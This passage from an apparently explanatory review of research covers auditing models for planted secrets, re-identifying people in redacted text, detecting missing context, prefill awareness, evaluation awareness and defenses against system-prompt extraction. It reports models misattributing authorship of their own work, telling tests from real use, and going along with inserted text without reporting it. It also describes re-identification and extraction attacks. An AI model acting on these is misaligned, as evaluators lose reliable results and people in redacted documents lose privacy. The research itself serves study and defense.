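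Experimenters can also run the same method on a model without the secret. When Cywiński and colleagues took their internal readings from the original Gemma, the auditor guessed the secret word 9 to 30 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent from the hints alone. So the useful readings must have come from the training, and irrelevant readings made the auditor less accurate. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for Opus 4.5, because nobody outside Anthropic has a copy that was not trained on the soul document.

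A secret planted by brief training can be easier to find than a real one. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and gender models without any unrelated conversations. The internal methods worked unrealistically well on the Taboo model because the narrow training had biased its internal values toward the secret. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as much ordinary chat data.

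The ranking of methods can also change. Simulated user turns were the best method for all three planted secrets, but on the censored Qwen models they produced less honest answers than ordinary questions. The larger model usually finished the user's message and then wrote a censored reply to it, while the smaller one tended to stop after a few words. Prefills did better, and so did filling the context with earlier questions and answers, even ones unrelated to honesty.

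The Qwen models are a useful middle case because their developer trained in the censorship for its own purposes, but the researchers could check the answers against publicly known facts. If a shop used its assistant to hide a defect known only inside the company, an auditor could find that the assistant avoids the subject but would have no list of facts to check its answers against.

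## Filling in what was removed from a document

The censored Qwen models contained many of the facts they withheld. But when someone blacks out a name before a model receives a document, the name may be missing from both the context and the model. The kitchenware shop's software left the same kind of gap when it cut the recall notice from the product page.

A model can draw on three sources to fill in text removed from a document. The surrounding words may contain a clue, as when a letter with the city's name removed still mentions climbing the Eiffel Tower. General knowledge, in this case that the tower is in Paris, connects the clue to the answer. The model may also have memorized the original letter during training.

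Only the first two sources involve inference. A model that remembers a court ruling can restore a masked name even if the rest of the text gives no clue, but it might fail on a similar ruling it has never seen. Success on public documents is therefore weak evidence that a model can fill in private ones, unless the experimenter has ruled out memory. The surest way to do that is to test the model on newly written documents. With existing documents, an experimenter can delete the clues along with the answer. If the model still answers correctly, it is remembering or getting lucky.

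### A redacted personnel note

Suppose the company that owns the shop has 2,400 employees, and a personnel note reads: "[NAME], a quality inspector in Harwick who joined in March 2019, spent two weeks at [HOSPITAL]."

Thirty employees are quality inspectors. Two of them work in Harwick, and only one of those two joined in March 2019. No single clue identifies anyone, since 150 people work in Harwick and 40 joined that month. But if the three facts are unrelated, the expected number of other employees who match all of them is:

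2,399 × (30 / 2,400) × (150 / 2,400) × (40 / 2,400) ≈ 0.03

The note therefore almost certainly identifies one person without naming them. A reader needs a staff list or something like it to find the name. A model that has only the note can only guess a plausible name, such as Sarah Mitchell, which would read just as well as the right one.

The typed placeholder "[HOSPITAL]" also suggests that the two-week absence was medical, which may be the most sensitive fact in the note. With a black bar in its place, the absence could have been a training course or a visit to a supplier. If Harwick has only one hospital, the reader can probably fill in its name too. Even if the note left out the joining date, a colleague who knew which of the two Harwick inspectors had been ill could use the placeholder to identify the person.

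*BodhiPromptShield* (2026), which describes a privacy filter for prompts, lists two alternatives to typed placeholders. One is a vaguer description, such as "a residential address in a major city", but according to the paper this does not control the exposure of identifiers. The other is an opaque token whose meaning is stored in a table on the user's side. An opaque token reveals less than a typed one, but it also gives the model less context for its task.

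### Plausible passages and correct ones

A model that can write something to fit a gap may not be able to recover the missing text. Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, removed one to three sentences from short stories, news articles and Wikipedia pages, and asked 20 open models to fill the gaps. The 9,142 test items came from public collections.

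Another model graded the new passages on fluency, faithfulness to the surrounding text, coherence, consistency and informativeness, but not on whether they matched the missing passages. The researchers calculated similarity to the original separately, as the average of five automatic measures, and neither column in the table is an accuracy rate.

| Instructions | Quality (out of 5) | Similarity to the original (0 to 1) |
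|---|---|---|
| The text with its gap and nothing else | 3.70 | 0.298 |
| Moderately detailed | 3.80 | 0.348 |
| Very detailed, with examples | 3.64 | 0.295 |
| Moderately detailed, reasoning step by step | 3.82 | 0.364 |
| Moderately detailed, considering alternative events | 3.65 | 0.355 |

The last two rows cover only the ten largest models. These models scored about 3.80 and 0.36 with the moderate instructions alone, so step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference.

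A passage's quality had little relation to its similarity to the original text. The small model Gemma-2-2B had the highest quality score in the study, 4.02. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B scored 3.64 with the same instructions but came closer to the original. In a comparison of ten models with moderate instructions, about 63 percent of the passages averaged above 4 for quality. Across the whole study, fewer than 0.15 percent of nearly 1.3 million passages came close to the original wording.

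Hossain and colleagues take that last figure as evidence that the models were not reciting remembered text. The figure does rule out widespread copying, but a model could remember what happened in a news story without reproducing the sentence. The reasoning tests were compared with the same task under moderate instructions, not with guesses made without the story, so the results don't show how much the surrounding text helped. Context did seem to affect quality. When three sentences were missing near the start of a five-sentence story, 16 percent of the passages scored below 2, compared with under 2 percent in stories of 20 sentences or more.

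### Recovering the exact words

Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, used a much stricter test, counting a guess only if it reproduced the masked words exactly. For each gap, their program searches a collection of documents for related passages and gives them to a language model, which proposes the missing words. The program inserts the proposal before moving on to the next gap.

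The researchers varied what the program could search. The table gives the percentage of gaps that a small model trained for this task filled exactly.

| Documents the program could search | Wikipedia biographies | Court rulings | Synthetic clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 0.8 | 18.3 |
| Related background documents | 7.6 | 11.3 | 18.9 |
| Background and other documents of the same kind | 9.6 | 14.3 | 42.3 |
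| All of these and the original document | 80.1 | 66.0 | 90.9 |

The first row is the baseline, which reflects both inference from the surrounding words and anything the model remembers. The biographies and rulings are on the public web, and Charpentier and Lison acknowledge that the model may have seen them in training. Memory can explain at most the 6.3 and 0.8 percent in that row, although retrieved passages might help a model remember more. Without any search, the model did best on the clinical notes even though they were new, probably because they are so formulaic.

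The high figures in the last row show that the program can find an original and copy from it, not that it can infer what is missing. Similarly, the figure for the clinical notes jumped to 42.3 percent because most patients had several notes, and the program could find the missing details in another of the same patient's notes.

Even the 11.3 percent for court rulings is a high estimate, because the background documents included articles that a language model had written about the test cases themselves. A stranger would not always have such summaries. Names and other direct identifiers were especially hard to recover. The program restored none of them without a search and 0.8 percent with the background documents.

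In a follow-up, *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025), the same researchers filled the gaps in several different orders, because each guess becomes part of the context for the next. For each gap, they added up the probabilities of matching guesses:

score of c = sum of pᵢ over the attempts i that proposed c

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to its guess in attempt i. With background documents alone, this consistency check raised exact recovery from 12.1 percent for the best single order to 14.5 percent. A version of the model that reasons before answering reached 15.3 percent, and it restored 57.2 percent when the program could search the original rulings.

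### Sanitized prompts

Some people remove private details from a prompt before sending it to a commercial model. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) warns that this often removes less of the sensitive information than people believe.

*PromptGraph* (Gu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven sanitizers on medical questions, chat dialogues and programming requests. It measured two attacks separately. The first succeeds if the attacker recovers the exact hidden value, such as a phone number, and the second if the attacker infers its type or meaning. The table gives the attacks' success rates against four of the sanitizers, with Llama 3.1 8B answering the prompts.

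| Sanitizer | Exact value recovered | Type or meaning inferred |
|---|---|---|
| RegexMasking (fixed patterns) | 8.7% | 70.0% |
| HaS | 28.3% | 70.5% |
| InferDPT | 7.8% | 47.2% |
| PromptGraph | 4.5% | 34.7% |

With fixed patterns, an attacker could usually identify the type of secret a prompt contained but rarely the secret itself. Gu and colleagues compare the tools with one another and give no success rate for blind guessing. An attacker who always named the most common type of secret would sometimes be right, so it's unclear how much of the 34.7 percent comes from clues in the prompt.

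PromptGraph uses opaque placeholders and keeps their types on the user's computer. It also hides more of the surrounding text, so the experiment can't show how much the placeholders alone helped. To choose what to hide, PromptGraph estimates how much each phrase contributes to an inference:

contribution of phrase i = largest value, over all sensitive attributes a, of G(a given the prompt) − G(a given the prompt without i)

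G is a local program's estimate of how strongly the text reveals an attribute, with negative values counted as zero. When the researchers switched this calculation off, exact recovery rose from 4.5 to 23.3 percent, and inference of the type or meaning rose from 34.7 to 55.5 percent. Ordinary phrases near a secret therefore helped the attacker considerably, but hiding them made the prompts less useful. With PromptGraph, Llama answered only 24.8 percent of the medical questions correctly, close to the 20 to 25 percent that guessing would achieve on multiple-choice questions with four or five options.

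Some sanitizers replace words at random with similar ones instead of masking them. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) describes an attack on these tools. The attacker collects similar texts, runs them through the same sanitizer, and shows a language model the before and after versions as examples. The model then rewrites the sanitized target text to be clean and coherent. Because the instructions ask for coherent text, a fluent result doesn't show that the model recovered the original.

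### Inferring who wrote a text

An attacker may not need to recover the removed words to learn what they would have revealed. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) had language models infer personal attributes such as location and income from Reddit users' comments. The models' first guess was right up to 85 percent of the time, and one of their top three guesses was right up to 95 percent of the time. These figures combine attributes that are not equally easy to guess by chance, since there are far fewer income brackets than towns.

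People are not good at anticipating such inferences. In *Beyond PII* (Wang and Feamster, 2026), 240 people in the United States judged what a model could infer from short texts and did only slightly better than chance.

Newer work measures whether the remaining clues identify a person. For *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) took combinations of attributes from US census records, added invented names and contact details, and had a model write conversations containing this information. After an anonymization tool processed each text, GPT-4.1 tried to infer the attributes. It could not have memorized the originals because the texts were new. The researchers counted a person as re-identified if GPT-4.1 recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or if its correct guesses gave a better than one in five chance of picking out the right person in the US population.

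Without anonymization, the success rate was 100 percent for attributes stated plainly, 98 percent for those written in unusual ways and 32 percent for those only implied. After anonymization, the averages across the tools were 44, 69 and 28 percent. The 44 and 69 percent figures include many identifiers that the tools missed, so GPT-4.1 could often read the answer instead of inferring it. The rate for implied attributes is better evidence about inference, and it hardly changed because the tools rarely detected implied clues. Krčo and colleagues chose records whose attributes were already rare in combination, so these rates don't describe ordinary people.

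Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, asked models to name the real people in 822 interviews. A model wrote the interviews using facts about people who had identified themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. The models tested could have memorized facts about these people, which counts here as general knowledge, but not the interviews themselves. Without web search, three open models named the right person in 15 to 28 percent of the interviews. With search, the five best setups reached 47 to 48 percent.

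Among the six strongest setups with search, only 18 to 45 percent of all proposed names were correct. When the researchers kept only the names that a model had marked as high confidence, 89 to 97 percent were correct. This filter is less dependable without search. When DeepSeek-V4 Flash reported very high confidence, it was right 99 percent of the time with search but only 55 percent without it.

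Masking names, places and similar terms lowered average accuracy only from 75 to 62 percent on 143 interviews. Wen and Li chose interviews in which at least one model had already succeeded, so both figures are higher than they would be for the full set. But the comparison shows that most of the evidence was in ordinary descriptions of people's work, as in the personnel note.

Real interviews were harder to match. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026) used an agent with internet access to identify participants in interviews that Anthropic had published without names. According to Wen and Li, that method identified 9 of 33 scientists. Wen and Li examined all 1,250 interviews, including those with people in other jobs, and found 43 matches (3.4 percent). Neither group had a list of participants' names to check its matches against.

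### RedacBench

Sensitive information isn't always about a person. Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) collected 514 texts for *RedacBench*, mostly emails from the energy company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state. They broke the content down into 8,053 short statements, including some that a reader would have to infer. In one email, the writer asks for help financing a 134-unit apartment complex, and one of the statements is that the writer wants a loan without personal guarantees from the investors.

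In each test, a model redacts a text according to a written policy, such as keeping investment details confidential. GPT-4.1-mini then judges whether a reader could still infer each statement. The security score is the percentage of sensitive statements that a reader can no longer infer, and the utility score is the percentage of other statements that a reader can still infer.

| Model | Security: masking words | Security: rewriting once | Security: rewriting twice | Utility: masking words | Utility: rewriting once | Utility: rewriting twice |
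|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6 | 59.5 | 68.5 | 78.3 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5 | 38.9 | 72.3 | 77.1 | 80.2 | 48.7 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.6 | 63.5 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 59.1 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.8 | 63.4 | 80.9 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 37.6 |

Whichever model did the masking, about half or more of the sensitive statements could still be inferred. Rewriting removed more of them but also destroyed much of the harmless content. If the scores for security and for preserving harmless content are added together, a program that deletes statements at random would get about 100, and perfect redaction would get 200. The 11 models in the study, each with three methods, scored between 116 and 128, so the best security scores came mostly from removing more of everything. All these models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

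The evaluator makes few mistakes when the answer is clear. It missed 1.5 percent of the statements that the original texts supported. When the researchers removed the evidence for a statement, the evaluator still judged that statement inferable 2.6 percent of the time. If the same error rates apply to the redacted texts, GPT-5-mini's 80.9 should be about 83.

The Enron and Clinton emails have been public for years, and Jeon and colleagues warn that the evaluator may remember them. The second error rate is evidence that it did not often rely on memory. If it had, it would have accepted far more than 2.6 percent of the statements whose evidence was gone.

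The evaluator, GPT-4.1-mini, may not represent a real reader well. It receives the statement and only has to decide whether the text supports it, while a stranger would have to think of the statement first. But a colleague of the writer, or a model with web search, might infer things that the evaluator could not.

The researchers also tested redacting text one passage at a time, as might happen in a live conversation. GPT-4.1-nano's security score fell from 64.1 to 55.2. They attribute the drop to sensitive details that the model could recognize only by seeing later passages. But its utility score rose from 52.6 to 60.9, so part of the drop may have come from removing less text.

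## Whether models notice that their own context is missing or altered

In the experiments on filling gaps in documents, researchers showed the model where text was missing. But if the kitchenware shop's software closes up the space where the recall notice was, the assistant receives a page that reads normally, and nobody asks it to check for missing text.

The assistant could still avoid misleading the customer if it detected that something was missing from the page, or if it recognized that the lack of a recall notice doesn't prove there was no recall. Noticing that someone has rewritten the assistant's earlier replies is a different ability, because the model has to recognize that the words are not its own. How well models do these things also affects the validity of other research, since many safety tests give a model an edited context and assume that it won't notice.

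### Finding lines that someone removed

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could detect missing text in a very easy case. It gave 14 models a document followed by a copy with about 10 percent of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines, which a simple program could do perfectly. The 4,302 test items used poems, number sequences and proposed code changes from GitHub, and the prompts averaged about 5,000 tokens.

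The score combines the number of missing lines that a model lists (c), the number it overlooks (m) and the number of lines it wrongly lists as missing (w):

F1 = 2c / (2c + m + w)

A model that listed every line of the original would score about 18 percent.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
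| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 30.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

Reasoning helped a little, raising Gemini's average from 63.6 to 71.2 and Claude's from 66.9 to 69.6. But it used about 8,000 extra tokens per item, more than the average prompt contains.

The researchers also tested whether three models could spot inserted lines about Harry Potter instead of missing lines. The models scored nearly 99.5 percent on poems and at least 86.2 percent on code changes, so the number of edits did not make the original task hard. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because a sentence about Harry Potter stands out in a block of code even to someone who has never seen the original, while a poem with a line missing may look complete.

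Models did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that scattered gaps interrupt a model more often as it copies out the missing text. The scoring may also contribute. Suppose a model finds 80 percent of missing lines and wrongly lists 2 percent of the lines still present. It would score about 81 percent on documents missing 10 of 100 lines, but only about 42 percent on documents missing one of 100.

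These models are all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard format for describing machine learning tests, includes a rerun in which Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, scored about 98.6 percent on poems. Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, a page of collected published results, lists 100 percent on numbers for the same rerun. For code changes it lists 44.7 or 23.4 percent, depending on how the test code was produced. Wizwand names the model as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its figures need some caution. The two code-change scores also differ by 21 points, which makes it risky to compare either with the original scores.

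Scores for models released in 2026 are hard to find. The top score on the AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, is still 71.2, which is probably a poor guide to how well current models compare two poems.

In practice, people checking a text for missing content rarely have an intact copy to compare it with. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested models that check a clinical note against the transcript of the medical consultation. Each of the 500 test pairs had a correct note and a copy with one error, which was a removed fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. The study measured how reliably each of eight setups gave the flawed note the lower score. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the setups scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for removed ones.

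Rewording the instructions did not solve the problem. It helped more to have the model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one was in the note, instead of asking it what was missing. One version of this method caught 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of the correct ones. Another caught 24.6 percent and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent. The shop's assistant could not use either version, because it has no second document to list facts from.

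### Why marked gaps are easier

Models score much higher when a visible marker shows where text was removed. When Fu and colleagues put a "missing line" tag in place of each removed line, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3 percent, GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5 to 52.1 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. They report an average relative gain of 41.9 percent, or about 18 percentage points. A row of ten underscores helped less.

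The researchers' explanation concerns attention. For the token it is processing, the model computes a list of numbers called a query, q, and compares it with a similar list, the key k, for each earlier token. Leaving out a scaling factor, the weight that earlier token j receives is:

weight of token j = exp(q · kⱼ) / sum over all available tokens i of exp(q · kᵢ)

A line deleted from the copy has no tokens there and therefore no attention keys. Because attention weights always add up to 1, a model searching for the missing line puts all its attention on other text. A placeholder in the line's place has keys that the model can attend to.

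The results fit this hypothesis but do not establish it. Placeholders would help almost any reader, because they show how many lines are missing and where. GPT-4.1-mini scored only 52 percent even with placeholders, although the original in its context contained the missing lines, so it must have had some other difficulty, perhaps in lining up the two copies. A deletion also leaves a trace, because the next line in the copy is not the next line in the original. If Claude 4 Sonnet's score on poems is accurate, models that presumably also use attention can learn to use such traces.

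A marker showing where text is missing makes even more difference when the model has no original for comparison, because the model then only has to work out what would fit there. Language models are good at this because they learn to predict text from its surroundings.

With an unmarked gap, the model has to consider every place where text might be missing. Suppose the kettle's product page has 40 breaks between sentences. A model flags 90 percent of real cuts, but also 5 percent of ordinary breaks, where the subject merely changes. On an intact page, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

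1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87 percent

On a page with one cut, the model would flag the cut 90% of the time, but it would also flag an average of 1.95 ordinary breaks, so about two thirds of its flags would be wrong. A model that reported no gaps would often be more useful than one that reported all of these.

Removing text from a model's context sometimes leaves no clue in what remains. Most product pages for kettles have no recall notice, so a page that has lost one may look like any other. If the remaining text is equally likely with or without a cut, no reader could detect the cut from the page alone. A model's failure to mention a cut shows a weakness only if the remaining text contains a clue, such as a warranty paragraph that refers to "the notice above".

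When Fox and colleagues tried to remove all traces of a fact from a clinical note, 44 percent of their attempts failed, mostly because the fact remained in some form or the note no longer read naturally. But both of their improved detection methods tended to miss a deletion when the note still stated the fact elsewhere.

### When a missing record means "no"

An assistant that detects no gap can still mislead the customer by reading too much into what it sees. Suppose the customer asks whether the kettle has ever been subject to a recall, and the assistant's list of recalls doesn't mention it. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give a rule for when "no" is justified. If S(q) is everything the question asks about and S(E) is everything the evidence covers, then:

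answer "no" if the evidence is complete for S(E) and S(q) ⊆ S(E); otherwise answer "unknown"

An official list of all kettle recalls would justify answering "no". The top 20 results of a search are incomplete, and a complete list of toaster recalls covers the wrong products, so neither would justify that answer.

The researchers built 2,500 pairs of test items. Both items in a pair have the same question and the same facts, but only one has a source that covers everything the question asks about. The right answer is "no" for that item and "unknown" for the other. The table gives percentages for three fairly small models. The last column shows the results when the prompt stated the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

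| Model | Wrongly answered "no" | Wrongly answered "unknown" | Both items right | Both right, with rule and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2 | 21.6 | 42.8 | 68.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8 | 11.8 | 47.6 | 79.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 76.0 | 0.9 | 23.2 | 70.9 |

Random guessing would get both items right 25 percent of the time, so Gemma did no better than chance without help.

The models had the most trouble when they had to infer from the type of source that it was incomplete. Even with the rule and reasoning, they correctly answered "unknown" for only 7 to 22 percent of these sources, but correctly answered "no" for 92 to 99 percent of the matching complete sources. Tests with real lists of conference papers showed a similar pattern. With the same help, Claude Haiku was right 98 percent of the time when the list was complete but covered only part of what the question asked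 about, and 28 percent of the time when the list contained only some of the relevant titles.

The test forces a choice between two answers, and a model in an ordinary conversation could hedge. The rule is also stricter than a customer needs, because an incomplete list still provides some evidence. Let p be the chance of a recall before anyone checks the list, and c the chance that the list would include it if it existed. If the list doesn't mention a recall, the chance that there was one is:

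p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

If p is 10 percent, a list that catches half of all recalls lowers the chance to about 5 percent, and one that catches 90 percent lowers it to about 1 percent.

The assistant would have to estimate c, and the models did badly at a similar task. When Min and colleagues had them write down the scope of the question, the coverage of the evidence and a final judgment, the models most often made their first mistake on coverage. If the shop's software removes all recall notices, c is zero and the lack of a notice is no evidence about whether the product was recalled. An assistant that assumed the product page was complete would wrongly reassure the customer.

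### Answering after a necessary clue is gone

Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, tested whether models stop when they lack information they need. They used 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. In each puzzle, the solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples and then translates new phrases. The researchers made two altered versions of each puzzle, one by deleting a random example and the other by deleting the example with the highest damage score:

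damage of example j = number of questions needing a word that appears only in example j

In a puzzle about Pali, for instance, two questions require the word *hoti* ("is"), which appears in only one example. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example had a score above zero.

The instructions told the models to use only the puzzle and to answer "N/A" if the information was insufficient. Of the 106 altered puzzles, GPT-5.4 abstained on none that it had answered in their original form, Gemini 3 Flash on two and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 21. Claude abstained almost equally often after random deletions (10) and targeted ones (11), so its abstentions did not track how much a deletion damaged the puzzle. These counts are per puzzle, and a deletion usually affects only some of a puzzle's questions, so the counts may miss cases where a model declined a single question.

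The models recognized much more of the damage when asked about it. Given the original puzzle, its answers and the version with the targeted deletion, Gemini identified 33 of the 46 damaged puzzles as unsolvable, Claude 28 and GPT-5.4 23. Part of the problem is therefore that models don't check for missing information while solving a puzzle.

"Unsolvable" is only approximate, because a solver might work out a missing word from parts of other words, and a model may remember the answers to puzzles that have been public for years. On 21 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well on an altered version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. The scores tied on 14 of these, perhaps because Gemini had already answered the damaged questions wrong in the original. They rose on the other seven, which could be chance, since each model tried each version only once. A correct answer after a deletion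 is therefore weak evidence that a model inferred what was missing.

### Recognizing someone else's words

A model may also have to judge whether it wrote the earlier text in its own turn. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with harmless preferences, such as a choice between indie games and blockbusters. They started with 1,527 questions and kept those that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for one side into the model's reasoning, the beginning of its reply or a complete earlier turn. When a model's hidden reasoning couldn't be edited, they put a visible imitation of it in the reply. Finally, they asked the model whether someone else had written any of its text, and it had to answer "me" or "not me".

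Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9 to 35 percent of the prefills that opposed its preferences, depending on where the text was, and none of its unaltered replies. The researchers summarize such results as balanced accuracy:

(share of prefills flagged + share of unaltered replies accepted) / 2

That gives Opus an accuracy of about 55 to 68 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An answer of "not me" was strong evidence of a prefill, but "me" was only weak evidence against one. If half of all replies contain an opposing prefill and Opus answers "me", there is still a 39 to 48 percent chance of a prefill.

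The result also depends on the prompt. With the most effective prompting, Opus flagged 95 percent of the prefills in its reasoning. Warning models in advance that their text might include prefills helped them detect more, but also made them disown more of their own text.

Models often returned to their usual answer without reporting the prefill, the text inserted into their output. When the prefill was in the reasoning, Opus did this in 25 percent of cases, and in another 11 percent it flagged the prefill but still went along with it. When the prefill was at the start of the reply, those figures were 12 and 28 percent. Across all models and prefill types, the correlation between detecting prefills and resisting them was only 0.08.

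Style mainly affected whether models detected inserted text, while preference mainly affected whether they resisted it. Having another model reword the inserted reasoning made Anthropic's models much more likely to flag it but had little consistent effect on whether they followed it. The odds that a model would depart from a prefill were 6.5 to 32.4 times higher when the prefill opposed its preference than when it agreed. This is unsurprising, since a model has little reason to depart from a prefill that matches its preference. A model that returns to indie games may have a stable preference for them without recognizing that anyone tampered with its text.

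Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found signs of authorship in a model's predictions even when nobody asked about it. They measured entropy, the uncertainty in the model's choice of the next token:

H = − sum over all tokens v of p(v) log p(v)

Llama 3.1 70B had a median entropy of 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web pages, equivalent to choosing among about 1.02 and 5.7 equally likely tokens, respectively. Chats and web pages differ in many ways, so the researchers also had five models answer the same 20 prompts and then read all the answers. Each model was more certain when reading its own answers than any other model's. The difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. Llama showed no such difference before the training that turned it into an assistant.

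The researchers call this recognition, but it may not require the model to have any idea of authorship. A model's own text consists of tokens to which it assigned high probability, and the researchers found that an internal measure of how surprising each incoming token is affects the model's uncertainty about the next one. They also found that models can report when someone has prefilled their response, but through a separate mechanism that operates just before the model answers the question. This separation could help explain why Wang and colleagues found so little connection between what models did and what they reported, although the two teams tested different models and measured different behavior.

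### What this means for tests that use prefills

Safety evaluators often use prefills to put a model into a rare situation. For example, they might write an earlier turn in which the model has begun to sabotage a task, then see whether it continues. If the model recognizes that turn as someone else's and stops, the evaluators learn little about what it would do after starting the sabotage itself. Suppose a model would continue its own sabotage 20 percent of the time but never continues sabotage that it recognizes as someone else's. If it recognizes 88 percent of the prefills, the evaluators will measure a sabotage rate of only 2.4 percent.

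In a test of this kind, Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88 percent of the prefilled misbehavior. This figure is unreliable as a recognition rate because Wang and colleagues had no examples of serious misbehavior by Opus itself for comparison, and a model may disown any bad behavior, whoever wrote it.

In another of their experiments, on a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 said it had not done most of its own successful work. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful work than failed work. In one case, the testing software had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a sign of who had written the text. Removing them substantially changed the results. An evaluator who hadn't noticed the tags could easily have thought that Opus recognized the writing.

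A more controlled test used 2,772 items based on existing conversations, in which a turn was either the original or a replacement from a known source. Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 0.80, meaning it would rate a random replacement as more suspicious than a random original about 80 percent of the time. But when simply asked to continue, models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. An evaluator therefore can't conclude that a model failed to notice a prefill just because it didn't mention it.

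### Inferring the situation without labels

Evaluators can try to disguise a test by removing explicit signs of it. This may not be enough, because the remaining details may still reveal that it is a test. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports that Needham and colleagues found models could distinguish tests from real use well above chance, even without explicit markers.

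Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, tried to remove subtler clues as well. They took 200 prompts that small open models had confidently classified as tests and had another model replace the test-like wording with wording typical of real use. On average, this changed the verdict in only 48.2 percent of cases. Altering the models' internal values as well raised the figure to about 70.5 percent.

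The models' explanations suggest why editing was not enough. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90 percent of the reasons they gave concerned formatting or artificial-looking details. In the largest models tested, that share was about 60 percent, and about 35 percent of reasons concerned the prompt's purpose or known tests the model remembered. But a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. The edits also added signs of real use, so the experiment doesn't show how much removing clues achieved by itself.

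Models can draw much broader conclusions from their context. In *What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically* (May 9, 2026), Phelps asked several assistants to treat the conversation as their only sample of the world since their training ended. The post includes answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which answered in both Anthropic's web app and Claude Code.

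Many answers mostly disclosed hidden text. GPT-5.5, for example, described rules about advertisements in ChatGPT and said that its instructions banned the phrase "let's take a breath". Phelps acknowledges having no direct evidence that the answers were not hallucinations. All the assistants gave the correct date, and GPT-5.5 and Claude's web app both placed the user in London. These matches suggest that the assistants had real hidden text but, as with the dates in earlier extractions, don't confirm other details, such as the advertising rules.

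Other answers went beyond what the text stated. In Claude Code, Opus 4.7 read in its instructions that Claude 4.X was the most recent model family and concluded that Claude 5 had not come out, but added that the line might be out of date. It also inferred from the user's system information that version 7 of the Linux kernel was out, and suggested checking this on a second machine.

In the web app, Opus 4.7 inferred with high confidence that the economy and infrastructure were running normally, partly because it saw "no disruption-shaped hole in the prompt". This absence does not justify the conclusion under the rule from Min and colleagues, because nobody writes a system prompt as a complete record of world events. The prompt might look the same during a serious recession. The mentions of sports leagues and working online services are better evidence, though they show only that the company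 expected those things to exist. GPT-5.5 was more careful and declined to infer anything about wars, economies or governments, because the conversation contained no direct evidence about them.

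## What protects hidden instructions, and what it costs

The kitchenware shop can stop its assistant from reciting the recall rule by telling the model to keep it secret, replacing the prompt with something an outsider can't use, or putting filters around the model. It is much harder to stop a customer from inferring the rule from the assistant's ordinary answers, because the shop doesn't want to change those answers.

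What an observer learns about a hidden prompt from an ordinary question depends on P(y given p), the probability of each reply y under each possible prompt p. To reduce what someone can learn this way, a defense must change those probabilities, which also changes the replies ordinary customers get.

### Telling the model to keep quiet

The easiest defense to add is a sentence in the system prompt. Zheng and colleagues gave four models known prompts and had JustAsk try to extract them. Some prompts had no protection, some had a general instruction not to reveal them, and others had a detailed instruction that described many types of attack and how to recognize and respond to them. The table shows the similarity between the extracted text and the real prompt.

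| Model | No defense | Simple instruction | Detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

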